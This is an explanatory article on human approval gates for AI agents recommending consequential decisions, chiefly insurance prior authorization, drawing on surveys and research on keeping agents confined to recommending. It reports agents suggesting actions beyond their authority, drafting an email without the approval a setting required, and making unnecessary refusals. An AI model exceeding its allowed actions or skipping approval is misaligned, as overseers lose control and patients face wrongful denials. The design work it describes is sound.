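# Human approval gates for AI agents that recommend consequential decisions

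## What an approval gate is

An approval gate is a point in a workflow where an AI agent's proposed action waits until an authorised person approves or rejects it. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps and can use tools such as databases, email or payment systems. Organisations use gates where an agent's wrong action could deprive someone of medical cover, money, credit or a job. In US health insurance, the law often requires a gate. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) lists Arizona, California and Nebraska among the states that no longer let an insurer deny care based solely on an AI tool's output.

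Most of the argument there concerns prior authorization, in which an insurer decides in advance whether to pay for a treatment. Prior authorization is one form of utilization review, an insurer's check of whether care is medically necessary, which can happen before, during or after treatment.

### One request, from arrival to letter

Ruth Keller, an invented patient, is 61 and has pain that runs from her lower back down her left leg. Her doctor wants to give her an epidural steroid injection, which puts an anti-inflammatory drug into the space around the spinal nerves. Her insurer requires prior authorization for the injection, so the doctor's office faxes a request with 40 pages of records.

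The insurer's agent first checks whether Keller is a member, whether the doctor is eligible to bill, and whether the procedure needs authorization. Then it compares the record with the coverage criteria. Keller's insurer is fictional, but its main criterion appears in real policies. UnitedHealthcare's *Epidural Steroid Injections Spinal Pain*, a policy for commercial and individual plans, requires radicular pain (pain that travels along a nerve root) that at least four weeks of conservative treatment have failed to relieve. Capital Blue Cross' *Medical policy*, in force since May 2026, has the same four-week requirement.

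The agent finds the leg pain and the physical examination. The only conservative treatment it finds is two weeks of ibuprofen, which the doctor mentions in the covering letter. It wrongly recommends denial because it has found less than four weeks of treatment. Keller also did six weeks of physiotherapy at another clinic, and her insurer counts physiotherapy. The agent missed the physiotherapy notes, which are on page 31 of the fax and badly scanned.

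So far, nothing has happened to Keller's cover. A recommendation proposes a decision but changes nothing for the person concerned. An action changes something outside the agent, such as by updating an entry in the claims system or posting a letter. This agent's engineers have given it no means of doing either. The distinction is easy to miss in general discussions of AI. For example, the federal definition quoted in KFF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026) groups together systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions".

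The case now joins a clinician's queue. Her screen shows the proposed denial, the reason for it and a link to the 40 pages. She can approve the denial, authorise the injection instead, or ask the doctor for more information. The recommendation becomes a decision when she signs, and the decision takes effect when the insurer's system records it and sends the letter. If she signs the denial, Keller receives an adverse decision, meaning one that denies, reduces, delays or ends something a person has asked for or already has. If she reads as far as page 31 and authorises the injection, her decision is an override, meaning one that departs from the recommendation.

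If she signs the denial, the letter gives the reason and explains how to appeal. Keller may then appeal, this time putting the physiotherapy notes on top.

Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, has used a version of this sequence since January 2026. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, private companies use AI and machine learning to help process requests in six states. The American Academy of Physical Medicine and Rehabilitation's page *WISeR Model* lists epidural steroid injections among the services covered. According to the *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, the company first confirms that the service is on the list, that the provider works in its territory and that the patient is an eligible beneficiary. Clinicians employed by the companies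 review refusals, which are called "non-affirmations", according to CMS's *WISeR Provider Fact Sheet*.

A gate also takes time. An unanswered request to make a payment or delete a file usually leaves things as they were, but Keller's leg keeps hurting while a decision is pending. In *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, which opposes WISeR, describes a veteran in Washington state whose back pain left him unable to walk. A WISeR contractor took three weeks to deny his steroid injection, and approval took another four. This is a single case chosen by an opponent of the program, though *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) also reports complaints of red tape from doctors and patients.

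### What a reviewer can get wrong

How often the reviewer overrides the agent is a misleading measure of how well a gate works. In an invented example, the agent recommends 100 denials, ten of them wrong, and the clinician overrides five. Three of her overrides correct wrong denials for patients in Keller's position. The other two reverse sound denials, so the insurer pays for injections that fail its criteria. Her catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects, is three in ten. Seven patients still receive a wrong denial, and her two mistakes bring the number of wrong outcomes to nine, compared with ten without her review.

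Her override rate is 5% whether all five overrides were good catches or none were. Calculating her catch rate requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, and the approval log doesn't contain that information. To find out, someone has to review the cases again without relying on the agent's answer.

Reviewers miss errors in at least two ways. Rubber-stamping means approving recommendations without examining the case, as when the clinician never opens the fax. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking, even when it is wrong. A fairly conscientious clinician can show this bias if she opens the fax, checks the covering letter the agent cited, agrees that two weeks is less than four, and stops. Requiring reviewers to open the file would address rubber-stamping but do little about automation bias.

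### Monitoring, sampling and appeal

People use "human oversight" and "human in the loop" for several arrangements that work differently. The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if no human acts.

| Control | When it operates | Who starts it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | Before the decision takes effect | The workflow, for every case it covers | The decision stays pending |
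| Monitoring | While the agent acts | A supervisor who is watching | The agent carries on |
| Sampling | After the event | An auditor who picks cases | The decision stands |
| Appeal | After the event | The person affected | The decision stands |

With monitoring, a supervisor at Keller's insurer might notice that denials of spinal injections have doubled since Tuesday and switch the agent off. That could spare many later patients, but it doesn't help patients who have already been sent denial letters unless someone reopens their cases.

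Auditors check a sample of decisions. CMS's *0119-Epidural Steroid Injection* covers a review of epidural steroid injections after Medicare has paid for them, under rules that let a contractor ask for documentation and reopen the earlier decision. An auditor who checks one case in fifty has time to check it properly and can estimate how often the whole process goes wrong, but the other forty-nine decisions go unchecked.

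WISeR combines a gate with sampling. According to a question-and-answer sheet from Warren County, New Jersey, a human clinician must review every non-affirmation, and CMS then audits the companies' determinations. Poor audit results lower a company's quality score and its pay, and a high rate of inaccuracy can end its participation in the programme.

Appeal leaves the work to the patient. Keller has to suspect that the denial was wrong, find the notes and meet the deadline, all while in pain. Appeals also catch only errors that hurt the person appealing, since hardly anybody contests a mistaken approval. Reaching an appeal can take several steps. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CMS Launches WISeR Model to Curb Medicare Overuse* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that after a non-affirmation a doctor may resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician, but that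 the standard Medicare appeal applies once the provider has submitted a claim and had it denied.

### The same structure outside insurance

In credit, a bank's agent reviews a small firm's accounts and recommends refusing a loan, and a loan officer signs the refusal. In hiring, an agent ranks 300 applicants and recommends rejecting 250, and a recruiter confirms the list before the emails go out. At a benefits office, an agent may compare wage records with a claimant's declared income and recommend stopping the payments, and a caseworker decides whether to stop them. In court, a risk-assessment tool rates the chance that a defendant will miss trial, and a judge rules on detention. Such a tool is often a scoring formula rather than an agent, but the judge has the same role as Keller's clinician, except that the judge can hear counterarguments from the defendant's lawyer, while the insurer's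 clinician usually has only the file.

In the simplest kind of approval gate, a coding agent stops and asks its user for permission to delete a directory. Unlike a loan officer or an insurer's clinician, that user is often the person a mistake would harm.

### How much insurers use AI

Sixteen states surveyed health insurers between November 2024 and January 2025 through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the standard-setting body of the state insurance regulators. In NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, 78 of 93 companies (84%) reported using AI or machine learning in their health insurance operations, which include marketing and data processing. IBTimes UK's *Health Care Coverage Is Now Decided by AI* misdescribes this figure as the share of health insurers using AI "for sensitive processes", such as prior authorization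 and fraud detection. The press release from NAIC (2025) more carefully describes the use as "in some capacity".

The definition of AI was also broad. Humphreys (2025) noted in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* that it includes generalized linear models, statistical techniques much older than anything now called an agent. Humphreys, the Pennsylvania insurance commissioner who chaired the surveys, put the share of health insurers that use, plan or explore AI at 92%, compared with 88% for car insurers, 70% for home insurers and 58% for life insurers. Those comparisons are unreliable because the car and home surveys excluded generalized linear models and because, as he conceded in InsuranceNewsNet's *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules*, the time between surveys skews the numbers.

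The useful figures for approval gates are those on prior authorization, where NAIC asked about approvals and denials separately. The counts below cover insurers that use AI for these decisions, plan to, or are exploring it.

| Market | Insurers selling in it | AI to review requests for approval | AI to review requests for denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual plans | 76 | 52 | 9 |
| Small-group plans | 67 | 47 | 7 |
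| Large-group plans | 66 | 45 | 5 |
| Student plans | 18 | 14 | 2 |

These counts include many companies that were only planning or exploring AI use. Among sellers of individual plans, 29 had AI in production for approvals and four for denials. NAIC's executive summary puts the share of companies using AI to deny prior authorizations at 12%, which counts all nine in the table; the four in production are about 5%. The figure of 29 is also uncertain, because only 18 companies reported having AI in production when asked separately about prior authorization as a whole. Still, the gap between approvals and denials is wide in every market, and several insurers wrote that their vendors may automate approvals only.

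All of this is self-reported and nearly two years old. According to KFF, insurers, doctors and hospitals are adopting AI much faster than the health system adopted electronic records, so current use is probably higher. Regulators' examinations may provide better information. Hilton (2025), in *NAIC’s 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, reported that regulators were committed to testing an evaluation tool on insurers in 2026 despite trade groups' objections.

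NAIC also asked insurers what share of their algorithms run without human intervention. Of the 84 companies that answered, 54 said none do. These answers don't show how many cases are decided without a person, because one algorithm that approves routine requests may handle more cases than twenty others combined. One company described what amounts to an approval gate. When a project carries a significant risk of harm to members, a person must review the AI output before anyone acts on it. Another company monitors how quickly its reviewers decide, to detect automation bias, in which reviewers accept AI output without properly checking it.

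None of these answers gives a catch rate. *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, which Knight wrote for the vendor CureIS Healthcare, describes reviewers at a large plan who concentrate on the complex cases, look over the lower-risk ones for irregularities and approve the batch. The system then records a name and a timestamp. Knight offers no data on how common this is, but Keller's file would carry the same name and timestamp whether or not the clinician had reached page 31. The possibility of such approvals raises the central question about approval gates, which is whether having a qualified person sign every denial stops many wrong ones.

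## How an agent is confined to recommending

A clinician who refuses to sign a wrong denial can stop it only if it can't be sent unsigned. Engineers can instruct the agent not to act, or they can withhold the tools and permissions it would need to act. The two designs look alike on the reviewer's screen but fail in different ways.

### An instruction and a missing tool

These agents run on a large language model, a program that generates text in response to the text it receives. That text includes the engineers' standing instructions, called the prompt. Keller's insurer could give its agent a tool that posts letters and instruct it in the prompt never to post a denial that a clinician hasn't approved. The agent would probably comply nearly every time, but nothing else would stop the letter if it didn't.

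Some commercial products rely on instructions. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as they stood in April 2026, many of them programming tools. Of the 14 mechanisms they counted for giving an agent written rules, five depended on the model's compliance, which they compare to asking the agent to promise to behave.

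In *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, Roy and Singh (2026) tested an insurance agent whose prompt told it not to issue binding decisions. The agent still suggested actions beyond its authority in seven of 25 tests of that limit and in three of the 500 cases in the main evaluation. None of these suggestions could have committed an insurer to anything, because the agent's tools only retrieved information.

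Adding a second model to criticise the first reduced both counts to zero, but 25 tests without a failure can't exclude a failure rate of one in ten. An agent that lacks the tool for an action can't fail in this way, although engineers can still make mistakes when they set up the system around it.

### Four layers of separation

The first limit is on the agent's tools. A read-only tool returns information and changes nothing. Keller's insurer lets its agent look up her membership, open the fax and search the coverage policy, but gives it no tool that writes to the claims system or posts a letter. The insurer can also enforce this limit in the database by giving the agent a login that only permits reading. Then, if a programmer later carelessly adds a tool that tries to write to the claims system, the agent still can't use it to deny care.

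The format of the agent's answer also matters, because other software reads the answer and could act on it. Engineers define a schema, a fixed list of allowed fields, and a program rejects any answer that doesn't fit. The schema for Keller's agent has fields for a recommendation, the facts that support it and any doubts, but none for a final status or an order to send something. This helps only if no other program treats the recommendation as an order. If the claims system copies "deny" from the recommendation into Keller's record overnight, the insurer has automatically denied the claim, even though the agent only recommended it.

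The last step of the workflow should also need a credential that the agent doesn't have. A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a system who is making a request. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that this once needed no special design, because the person who approved a change to a company's software typically also held the login that put it through. With an agent, the login may sit in the agent's own process while a person reads the change somewhere else, so the change can go through without that person. The paper proposes giving the credential to a separate program that acts only when it finds a valid approval. At Keller's insurer, the clinician would sign with her own login, and the separate program would release the letter.

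Finally, someone has to decide which actions need a signature, since a clinician shouldn't have to approve every database search. If the model chooses when to ask, the gate again depends on the model following an instruction. Ordinary code can apply the rules instead, and it does so the same way every time. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the rules specify the type of approval each kind of action needs, the qualifications the reviewer must have and the evidence she must see. Keller's insurer might let a request for a missing page go out unsigned and reserve the strictest requirements for denials.

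### A commercial underwriting agent

Roy and Singh combined read-only tools, a restricted answer format and a human checkpoint in an agent for commercial underwriting, the work of deciding whether to insure a business and on what terms. Their workflow is a state machine, a program that takes each case through fixed states and allows only certain moves between them.

1. **Ingest.** The system gathers the application, inspection reports, financial statements and the insurer's guidelines.
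2. **Analyze.** The agent, which runs on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, works through the risks, checks the guidelines and calculates a preliminary premium.
3. **Critique.** A second instance of the model, the critic, receives the draft and the reasoning behind it. Its prompt tells it to act as a sceptical reviewer, check every stated fact against the file and try at least one hypothetical scenario.
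4. **Revise.** The agent answers the critic's objections. It gets one round of this.
5. **Decision.** The agent recommends that the insurer issue the policy, decline it or refer the case, and lists the supporting facts and unresolved issues. Despite its name, this state produces only a recommendation.
6. **Record.** The system stores the final decision.

The human checkpoint comes between Decision and Record. An underwriter sees the recommendation with citations to the source documents, can question the agent about it in a chat window, and then accepts, changes or overrides it. Cases with high uncertainty go to a person straight away.

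In one test case, a restaurant stated on its application that it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed a full bar with cocktails. Without the critic, the agent missed the contradiction and recommended cover at the standard restaurant rate. The critic caught it, and the agent revised its recommendation to make cover conditional on resolving the contradiction. A human underwriter had independently noticed it too.

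Roy and Singh ran the agent on 500 cases and treated the decisions of experienced underwriters as correct. The critic raised the agent's agreement with the underwriters from 92% to 96% overall, and from 85% to 93% in the 150 most complex cases. The number of risky businesses that the agent would wrongly have insured fell from 18 to 5. The critic caught 87% of the real problems in the drafts, and about one in eight of its objections was unfounded.

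All of these figures measure the agent's recommendations before a person reviews them. The manual process scores 100% in the main comparison because the experts' decisions are the answer key, so the comparison can't show how a reviewer would improve or worsen the agent's results. Roy and Singh list the underwriters' override rate among their measures but report no figure for it. They warn that underwriters may rely too heavily on the recommendations.

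The time savings make that warning more pressing. Underwriters took five to ten minutes to review and adjust the agent's work, compared with a median of two hours to handle a case by hand. Part of the time saved is checking that a person no longer does. Roy and Singh call their results an upper bound on what the agent would achieve in production because the cases came from a curated dataset, not an insurer's live files.

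In about 3% of cases the agent recommended an unnecessary refusal or restriction, which Roy and Singh call arguably the safer way to fail. These errors are safer for the insurer, but a restaurant that can't get cover might not consider them safer, and neither would Keller.

### Tying an approval to what goes out

Suppose the log at Keller's insurer reads "denial approved, 2.00 pm" with the clinician's name. The entry doesn't record which letter she approved, which version of the coverage criteria she applied or which pages she saw. A program deciding at 6 pm whether to release a letter can't use this entry to check whether the approval covers that letter.

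Guarded Commits replaces the log entry with a record that a program can check. When a case opens, the system fixes which version of the rules will govern it and which earlier entries in the ledger count. The ledger is a list of approvals, and the system can add entries but can't change existing ones. When the reviewer decides, the ledger stores the evidence on her screen, her identity and credentials, the version of the rules, and a hash of the exact item she approved. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so changing one word of the letter produces a different code.

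The separate program that holds the credential then makes four checks before it acts:

- The case passed through the right kind of approval on the route it actually took.
- The reviewer decided under the rules and ledger entries fixed at the start.
- The item about to go out has the same hash as the item she approved. If she edited it, the ledger holds codes for the original, her edit and the result.
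- If the system reused an earlier approval or applied an automatic rule, it met the conditions for doing so.

If any check fails, the program blocks the action.

Suppose the clinician signs Keller's denial at 2 pm and the insurer posts its letters at 6 pm. At 4 pm the physiotherapy clinic faxes a clean copy of its notes, showing the six weeks of treatment that the agent missed. The outcome depends on what the notes change in the system.

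If the agent redrafts the letter to mention the notes, the hash no longer matches and the letter isn't sent. If the insurer opens a new case, the system can't carry over the clinician's approval, because an approval can be reused only when the evidence is equivalent. But if the letter is unchanged, all four checks pass and the denial goes out at 6 pm, even though the insurer now has better evidence. The letter is the one she approved, the rules are the same, and the ledger accurately records the evidence she saw, but none of the four checks tests for new evidence.

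Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their check establishes only that an approval covers the action on the recorded evidence, not that the reviewer decided correctly. Keller's insurer could add a fifth check that compares the current file with the one the clinician saw and returns the case to her if they differ. This would add some delay, because even a duplicate page or a change of phone number would send a case back unless the insurer specified which documents matter.

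The problem also appears in tests of existing software. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated a bank in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, where a user approved a transfer on condition that a reserve remained in the account. Another payment then used part of the money. The approved transfer went through anyway in all four such tests with each of three models. When the user withdrew approval for one transfer and approved another instead, the old transfer still ran before the software processed the new message.

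The other tests replayed 271,035 past records of code review, translation and writing assistance. Wherever a record included the approved item, the system reproduced its hash correctly. Nobody has yet compared the design with an approval system in daily use. The design's guarantee holds only if the agent has no access to the credential.

### Whether agents follow the answer

An approval gate must prevent rejected actions and ensure that approved ones are carried out. Deng and colleagues tested both together, because an agent that never did anything would pass a test that checked only whether rejected actions were prevented.

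Researchers gave three models (GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5) the customer-service tools of a simulated shop. Each model faced 100 situations in which an action, such as cancelling an order, awaited the customer's answer. Each situation ran twice from the same starting data, once with the customer approving the action and once with the customer rejecting it. The researchers determined what had happened from the shop's data, not the model's own account.

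| Model | Approved actions completed | Rejected actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The agents completed 293 of 300 approved actions and carried out none of the 300 rejected ones. For each model, carrying out no rejected actions in 100 tests is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3.7%. The seven incomplete approvals had various causes. In one case, the agent cancelled the first of two orders and then asked again about the second, which the customer had already approved. In another, it found a price difference and asked for confirmation, which may have been right. In a larger run, the agents left 68 of 3,300 approved actions incomplete, a similar rate.

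The software around the models did worse. Agents usually run inside a framework, a program that pauses them for approval and restarts them afterwards. In tests of the framework CrewAI, 336 of 672 approved actions never ran, because the framework recorded the approval but didn't resume the waiting step after certain kinds of pause. None of the 672 rejected actions ran. After the researchers repaired the fault, all 672 approved actions ran. Google's Agent Development Kit carried out only one of two approved cancellations whenever the customer's two approvals arrived in a combined reply. These tests focused on situations likely to cause trouble, so they don't show how often approvals are lost in ordinary use.

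A lost approval would be nearly as bad for Keller as a denial. If the clinician read page 31 and authorised the injection, but the authorisation never reached the claims system, Keller would still be waiting while the clinician believed she had settled the case.

The researchers found the opposite fault in workflows from n8n, a platform on which people automate tasks by connecting blocks. They tested 59 public workflows that contained an approval step, and in four of them the protected action went ahead after the reviewer chose "Reject". Three never checked the reviewer's answer. The fourth followed its rejection route but then recorded the status as "Approved". Checking only that each workflow contained a gate would have missed all four faults. An insurer should therefore press "Reject" on a test case and check whether a letter still goes out.

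### The forms a gate takes

Wang and colleagues found some kind of approval step in 15 of the 21 products they examined. The products differ in what the person has to approve.

| Form | What the person decides | Product with this form | Equivalent at Keller's insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | Whether one action goes ahead | ChatGPT's actions in outside services | Send this denial, or don't |
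| Edit before execution | Whether it goes ahead, and with what details | LangChain, a toolkit for building agents | Correct the stated reason, then send |
| Approve a plan | Whether a series of steps may begin | Devin, a programming agent | Check eligibility, gather records, compare with the criteria |
| Approve by risk tier | Which kinds of action need a person | Cursor, a code editor with administrator settings | Authorise routine requests automatically, send denials to a clinician |

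A plain choice between approving and rejecting is easy to build, but its value depends on what the person sees. Some products show little more than the question of whether to allow the action. A two-way choice also suits insurance poorly, because the clinician may want to ask the doctor for more information before approving or rejecting.

Editing solves part of that problem, but an edited action is a new action, so the system has to make sure it carries out the edited version. Guarded Commits does this with separate codes for the original, the edit and the result.

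Approving a plan takes one decision instead of many, but the person makes it before the agent has done the work. A clinician who approves a plan to compare Keller's file with the criteria hasn't approved a denial, since nobody knows yet what the comparison will show. Devin has a second checkpoint for this or a similar reason. After approving the plan, a person also reviews the finished code.

Risk tiers reduce the number of requests, which helps with approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as requests pile up, but they are safe only if cases are sorted correctly. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a sorting rule on past translations of Wikipedia articles. Under the rule, short passages from supposedly low-risk sources skipped human review if they passed automatic checks. It would have spared reviewers about 8% of all cases, but in roughly 63% of those, the human reviewer had originally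 made a different decision. Many of the differences may have been stylistic, and disagreement doesn't prove an error, but the researchers judged the rule unsafe. An insurer that sorted denials into "routine" and "complex" without a similar test could easily exempt denials that need human review.

Product settings don't always make clear who approves an agent's actions. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked the user about every action its permission settings covered. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had an option, off by default, to have a model review actions instead of the user. With that option on, the review may still be useful, but it is no longer an approval gate, because no person has to approve the action.

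### How often public workflows include a gate

Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, looked for human approval in 6,003 public n8n templates that use a language model. They traced the path from the model's output to any action in an outside service, such as sending an email or updating a database, and recorded what came between the two.

Only 167 templates (2.78%) had a person between a model's output and an outside action. In 2,509 (41.80%), the output passed through automatic checks or branching first, and in 1,592 (26.52%) it led to the action without either. In the remaining templates, the researchers could not trace any outside action to a model. Excluding those raises the share with a human gate to only 3.9%.

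The sample consists of templates that people published for others to copy. Many may be tutorials or demonstrations, and the most common task was writing text, such as emails and social media posts. A gate matters less for such text than for a decision about someone's medical cover. The study provides no direct evidence about insurers, whose workflows are private.

The count of human-gated templates could also be too low or too high. Tang and colleagues required explicit signs of human control, such as a dedicated approval step, so they would have missed a team that reviews drafts by some other means. But they counted a template as human-gated if a single route had a gate, even if other routes had none. The four faulty workflows that Deng and colleagues found also show that a gate in the diagram may not control anything. The figure is best read as evidence that people who share such templates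 seldom build in human approval. A company that starts from one will probably have to add its own.

### Influence without a decision

Several ordinary tasks blur the line between recommending and acting, because an agent can affect what happens to Keller without proposing or issuing a denial. It helps a designer to ask what would happen to Keller if the agent did one of these tasks badly and nobody noticed. Whether the law treats any of them as a decision is a separate question.

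**Ranking the queue.** An agent that only sorts cases for clinicians can still affect how long patients wait. The order hardly matters if the clinicians clear the queue every afternoon, but with a three-week backlog, a patient ranked low may stay in pain for three weeks. Letting the agent only move urgent cases up doesn't avoid this, since every case that moves up pushes others down. A limit on how long any case may wait, whatever its rank, protects patients better.

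**Extracting facts.** One of the n8n templates that Tang and colleagues studied in detail processes invoices. A model extracts the amounts and the supplier's name, the workflow routes the invoice based on them, and a person sees only the ambiguous cases. Automatic checks catch duplicates and badly formed data, but they don't compare the extracted figures with the original invoice. An insurer's prior authorization workflow could have the same weakness. If the agent wrongly records "two weeks of treatment" for Keller, and the workflow sends every case under four weeks to a fast queue for apparently clear denials, the error also reduces the chance that someone will find it.

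**Requesting documents** is an action, because the agent sends a message outside the insurer and the doctor's office has to respond. It may also be what Keller needs, since a request for physiotherapy records would have uncovered the missing notes. Requiring a signature for every request would slow a helpful step, but an agent that keeps asking for documents can delay a case indefinitely without ever recommending a denial. The insurer could allow one unsigned request per case and send any further request to a clinician.

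Drafting a denial letter changes nothing for Keller until the letter is sent, but it makes denial easier for the clinician. Sending the finished letter takes one click, while authorising the injection may mean writing something new. The insurer could have the agent prepare both letters, or wait for the clinician's decision before drafting either. Commercial software may not require permission for drafting. Michael and Roesner found that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, created an email draft without asking them even though they had chosen the setting "Needs approval". The harm was slight because nobody received an email, but a user who read the setting literally would have expected Claude to ask first.

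**Letting a deadline lapse.** Suppose the insurer closes any request that still lacks documents after 14 days, and the agent fails to notice that the physiotherapy notes have arrived. On day 15 the system closes Keller's case. Keller has no authorisation, although the agent has recommended nothing and no clinician has signed anything. The closing rule has bypassed the gate by turning inaction into a refusal. Another n8n template that Tang and colleagues describe has a better design, with separate routes for approval, rejection and no answer in time. It sends unanswered requests to a manager. Keller's insurer could similarly use a timer outside the agent to send the unanswered case to a clinician before the deadline passes.

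## Why denials are kept from the agent

An insurer doesn't have to put every outcome behind a gate. Keller's insurer could let its agent authorise injections unaided and require a clinician's signature only for denials. The NAIC survey found insurers much more inclined to use AI for approvals than for denials. The usual defence of this split is that wrong denials do more harm than wrong approvals. It rests on five claims:

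1. A wrong denial harms someone who didn't choose the risk.
2. Few people appeal, so most wrong denials stand.
3. An insurer that refuses someone owes her a judgment on her own case, with reasons.
4. Somebody must be answerable for the refusal.
5. A wrong approval usually costs the payer, who can audit it later.

Evidence could overturn the claims about harm, appeals and approvals. The claims about judgment and answerability concern what an insurer owes people, so they would apply even if the agent rarely made mistakes.

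### A risk the patient did not choose

If the clinician signs a mistaken denial, Keller spends more weeks in pain and may miss work or pay for the injection herself, while the insurer saves the price of the injection. The insurer also chose the agent and decided how much time the clinician gets for each file, and Keller had no say in either.

The size of the loss depends on the service. A month without chemotherapy is usually a much greater loss than a month without a steroid injection. Nearly everyone in Medicare Advantage, Medicare's private plans, needs prior authorization for some services. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), these are mostly expensive ones, such as hospital stays and chemotherapy. Nobody outside the insurers can add up the losses, because denial rates by type of service aren't routinely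 available (KFF, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*). CMS is piloting more detailed reporting this year and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027.

### How many denials patients appeal

Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024. KFF found that they denied 4.1 million (7.7%) in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, up from 7.5% in 2019, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials. So out of every 1,000 denials, about 885 were not appealed, 93 were fully or partly reversed and 22 were upheld.

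The newest figures, for 2025, come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). They cover non-urgent requests to the largest insurers in Medicare Advantage, Medicaid (public cover for people on low incomes) and the federal marketplace for individual plans.

| Market | Requests denied | Appealed denials overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
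| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% |
| Federal marketplace | 18% | 43% |

The 7.7% and 12% denial rates are calculated differently, so they don't show that Medicare Advantage denials jumped in a year. The 2024 figure counts every insurer's requests, including urgent ones, while the 2025 figure is an average for six large insurers, weighted by membership. That average gives more weight to UnitedHealth, which denied 12.8% of requests in 2024 but received relatively few per member. KFF describes the six insurers' denial rates as similar to its earlier findings. Insurers didn't have to publish how many appeals they received in 2025, so these figures can't be used to update the 11.5%.

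The low appeal rate makes it likely that most wrong denials stand. Even if all 93 reversals corrected real mistakes, uncorrected mistakes would outnumber them if more than about one in ten of the 885 unappealed denials was wrong. That seems plausible given how often appeals succeed, but KFF's figures aren't enough to confirm it.

### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

The 80.7% covers only denials that were appealed, and it may not match the error rate for all denials because the people who appeal aren't a random sample. A doctor who knows that the physiotherapy notes exist has a good reason to appeal, while a doctor whose patient had only two weeks of treatment may not bother. Selection can also work in the other direction, since some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal. KFF's figures for 2024 are consistent with an error rate of about 9%, if every unappealed denial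 was sound, and with one of about 81%, if unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones.

A reversal doesn't always mean the insurer made a mistake, either. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked documents. If Keller's doctor had never faxed the physiotherapy notes, the denial would have been correct based on the file, though a good reviewer might have asked for the notes. An appeal with the notes attached would still have succeeded.

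The appeals procedure also affects the reversal rate. In Medicare Advantage, an independent body automatically reviews any denial that the insurer upholds. The inspector general of the federal health department has suggested that this makes insurers review the first appeal more carefully. KFF reports that this may help explain why Medicare Advantage insurers reverse more denials than insurers in the other two markets. Comparisons between companies are also hard to interpret. In 2024 Centene reversed 95.5% of appealed denials and Kaiser 51.0%, but patients appealed only 1.6% of Kaiser's denials.

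To measure the error rate, someone would have to review the full record of each case in a random sample of all denials, including unappealed ones.

### Judgment, reasons and an answerable person

An insurer can apply its rules consistently and still fail to judge the individual. Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, describe a hypothetical patient with chest discomfort. A model puts the chance of acid reflux at 52%, muscular pain at 18%, and three dangerous causes at 30% in total. In the example, one reflux patient in 1,000 dies or has a cardiac arrest within 30 days. This patient's risk, averaged across all five diagnoses and weighted by their probabilities, is about 5.6%. If the insurer receives only the word "reflux" from the model and refuses a scan on that basis, it underestimates her risk more than fiftyfold. Humpherys and Jones argue that coverage decisions should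 depend on the patient's own risk, judged against a threshold that reflects the consequences of acting and of not acting.

That is a good argument for individual judgment, but the judge needn't be human, because software could pass on all the probabilities. A clinician can add the authority to depart from a criterion that fits the patient badly. Suppose physiotherapy had become unsafe for Keller after two weeks. She would fail the four-week requirement, and the agent would be right to report that. A clinician with discretion could authorise the injection anyway, but one who may only check whether the agent counted the weeks correctly would add little individual judgment by signing.

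The duty to give reasons doesn't clearly require a person either. "The record shows only two weeks of ibuprofen" is a useful reason whether a clinician or a model wrote it, because Keller can tell from it which documents to send.

Accountability is a better argument for involving a person. A regulator can question a clinician about what she read and discipline her if she signed a denial without reading the file. But the insurer would be accountable for its denials even without her, and her signature may help it shift the blame onto an employee who had a few minutes per file. Holding her responsible is fair only if she has the full record, enough time and the authority to refuse.

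### What a wrong approval costs

If the agent wrongly authorises an injection, the insurer pays for something its policy doesn't cover, but the insurer can audit the claim later and may recover the money. The patient's doctor ordered the treatment, so at least one qualified person thought it would help. If the agent wrongly denies an injection and no clinician reviews the denial, no qualified person has agreed with the decision.

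Still, wrong approvals can harm patients. An unnecessary epidural injection puts a needle near the spinal nerves for no benefit, and an audit can't undo any harm it causes. The doctor who ordered it may also have earned money from it. Payers pass the cost of the mistake on to other people through premiums or taxes.

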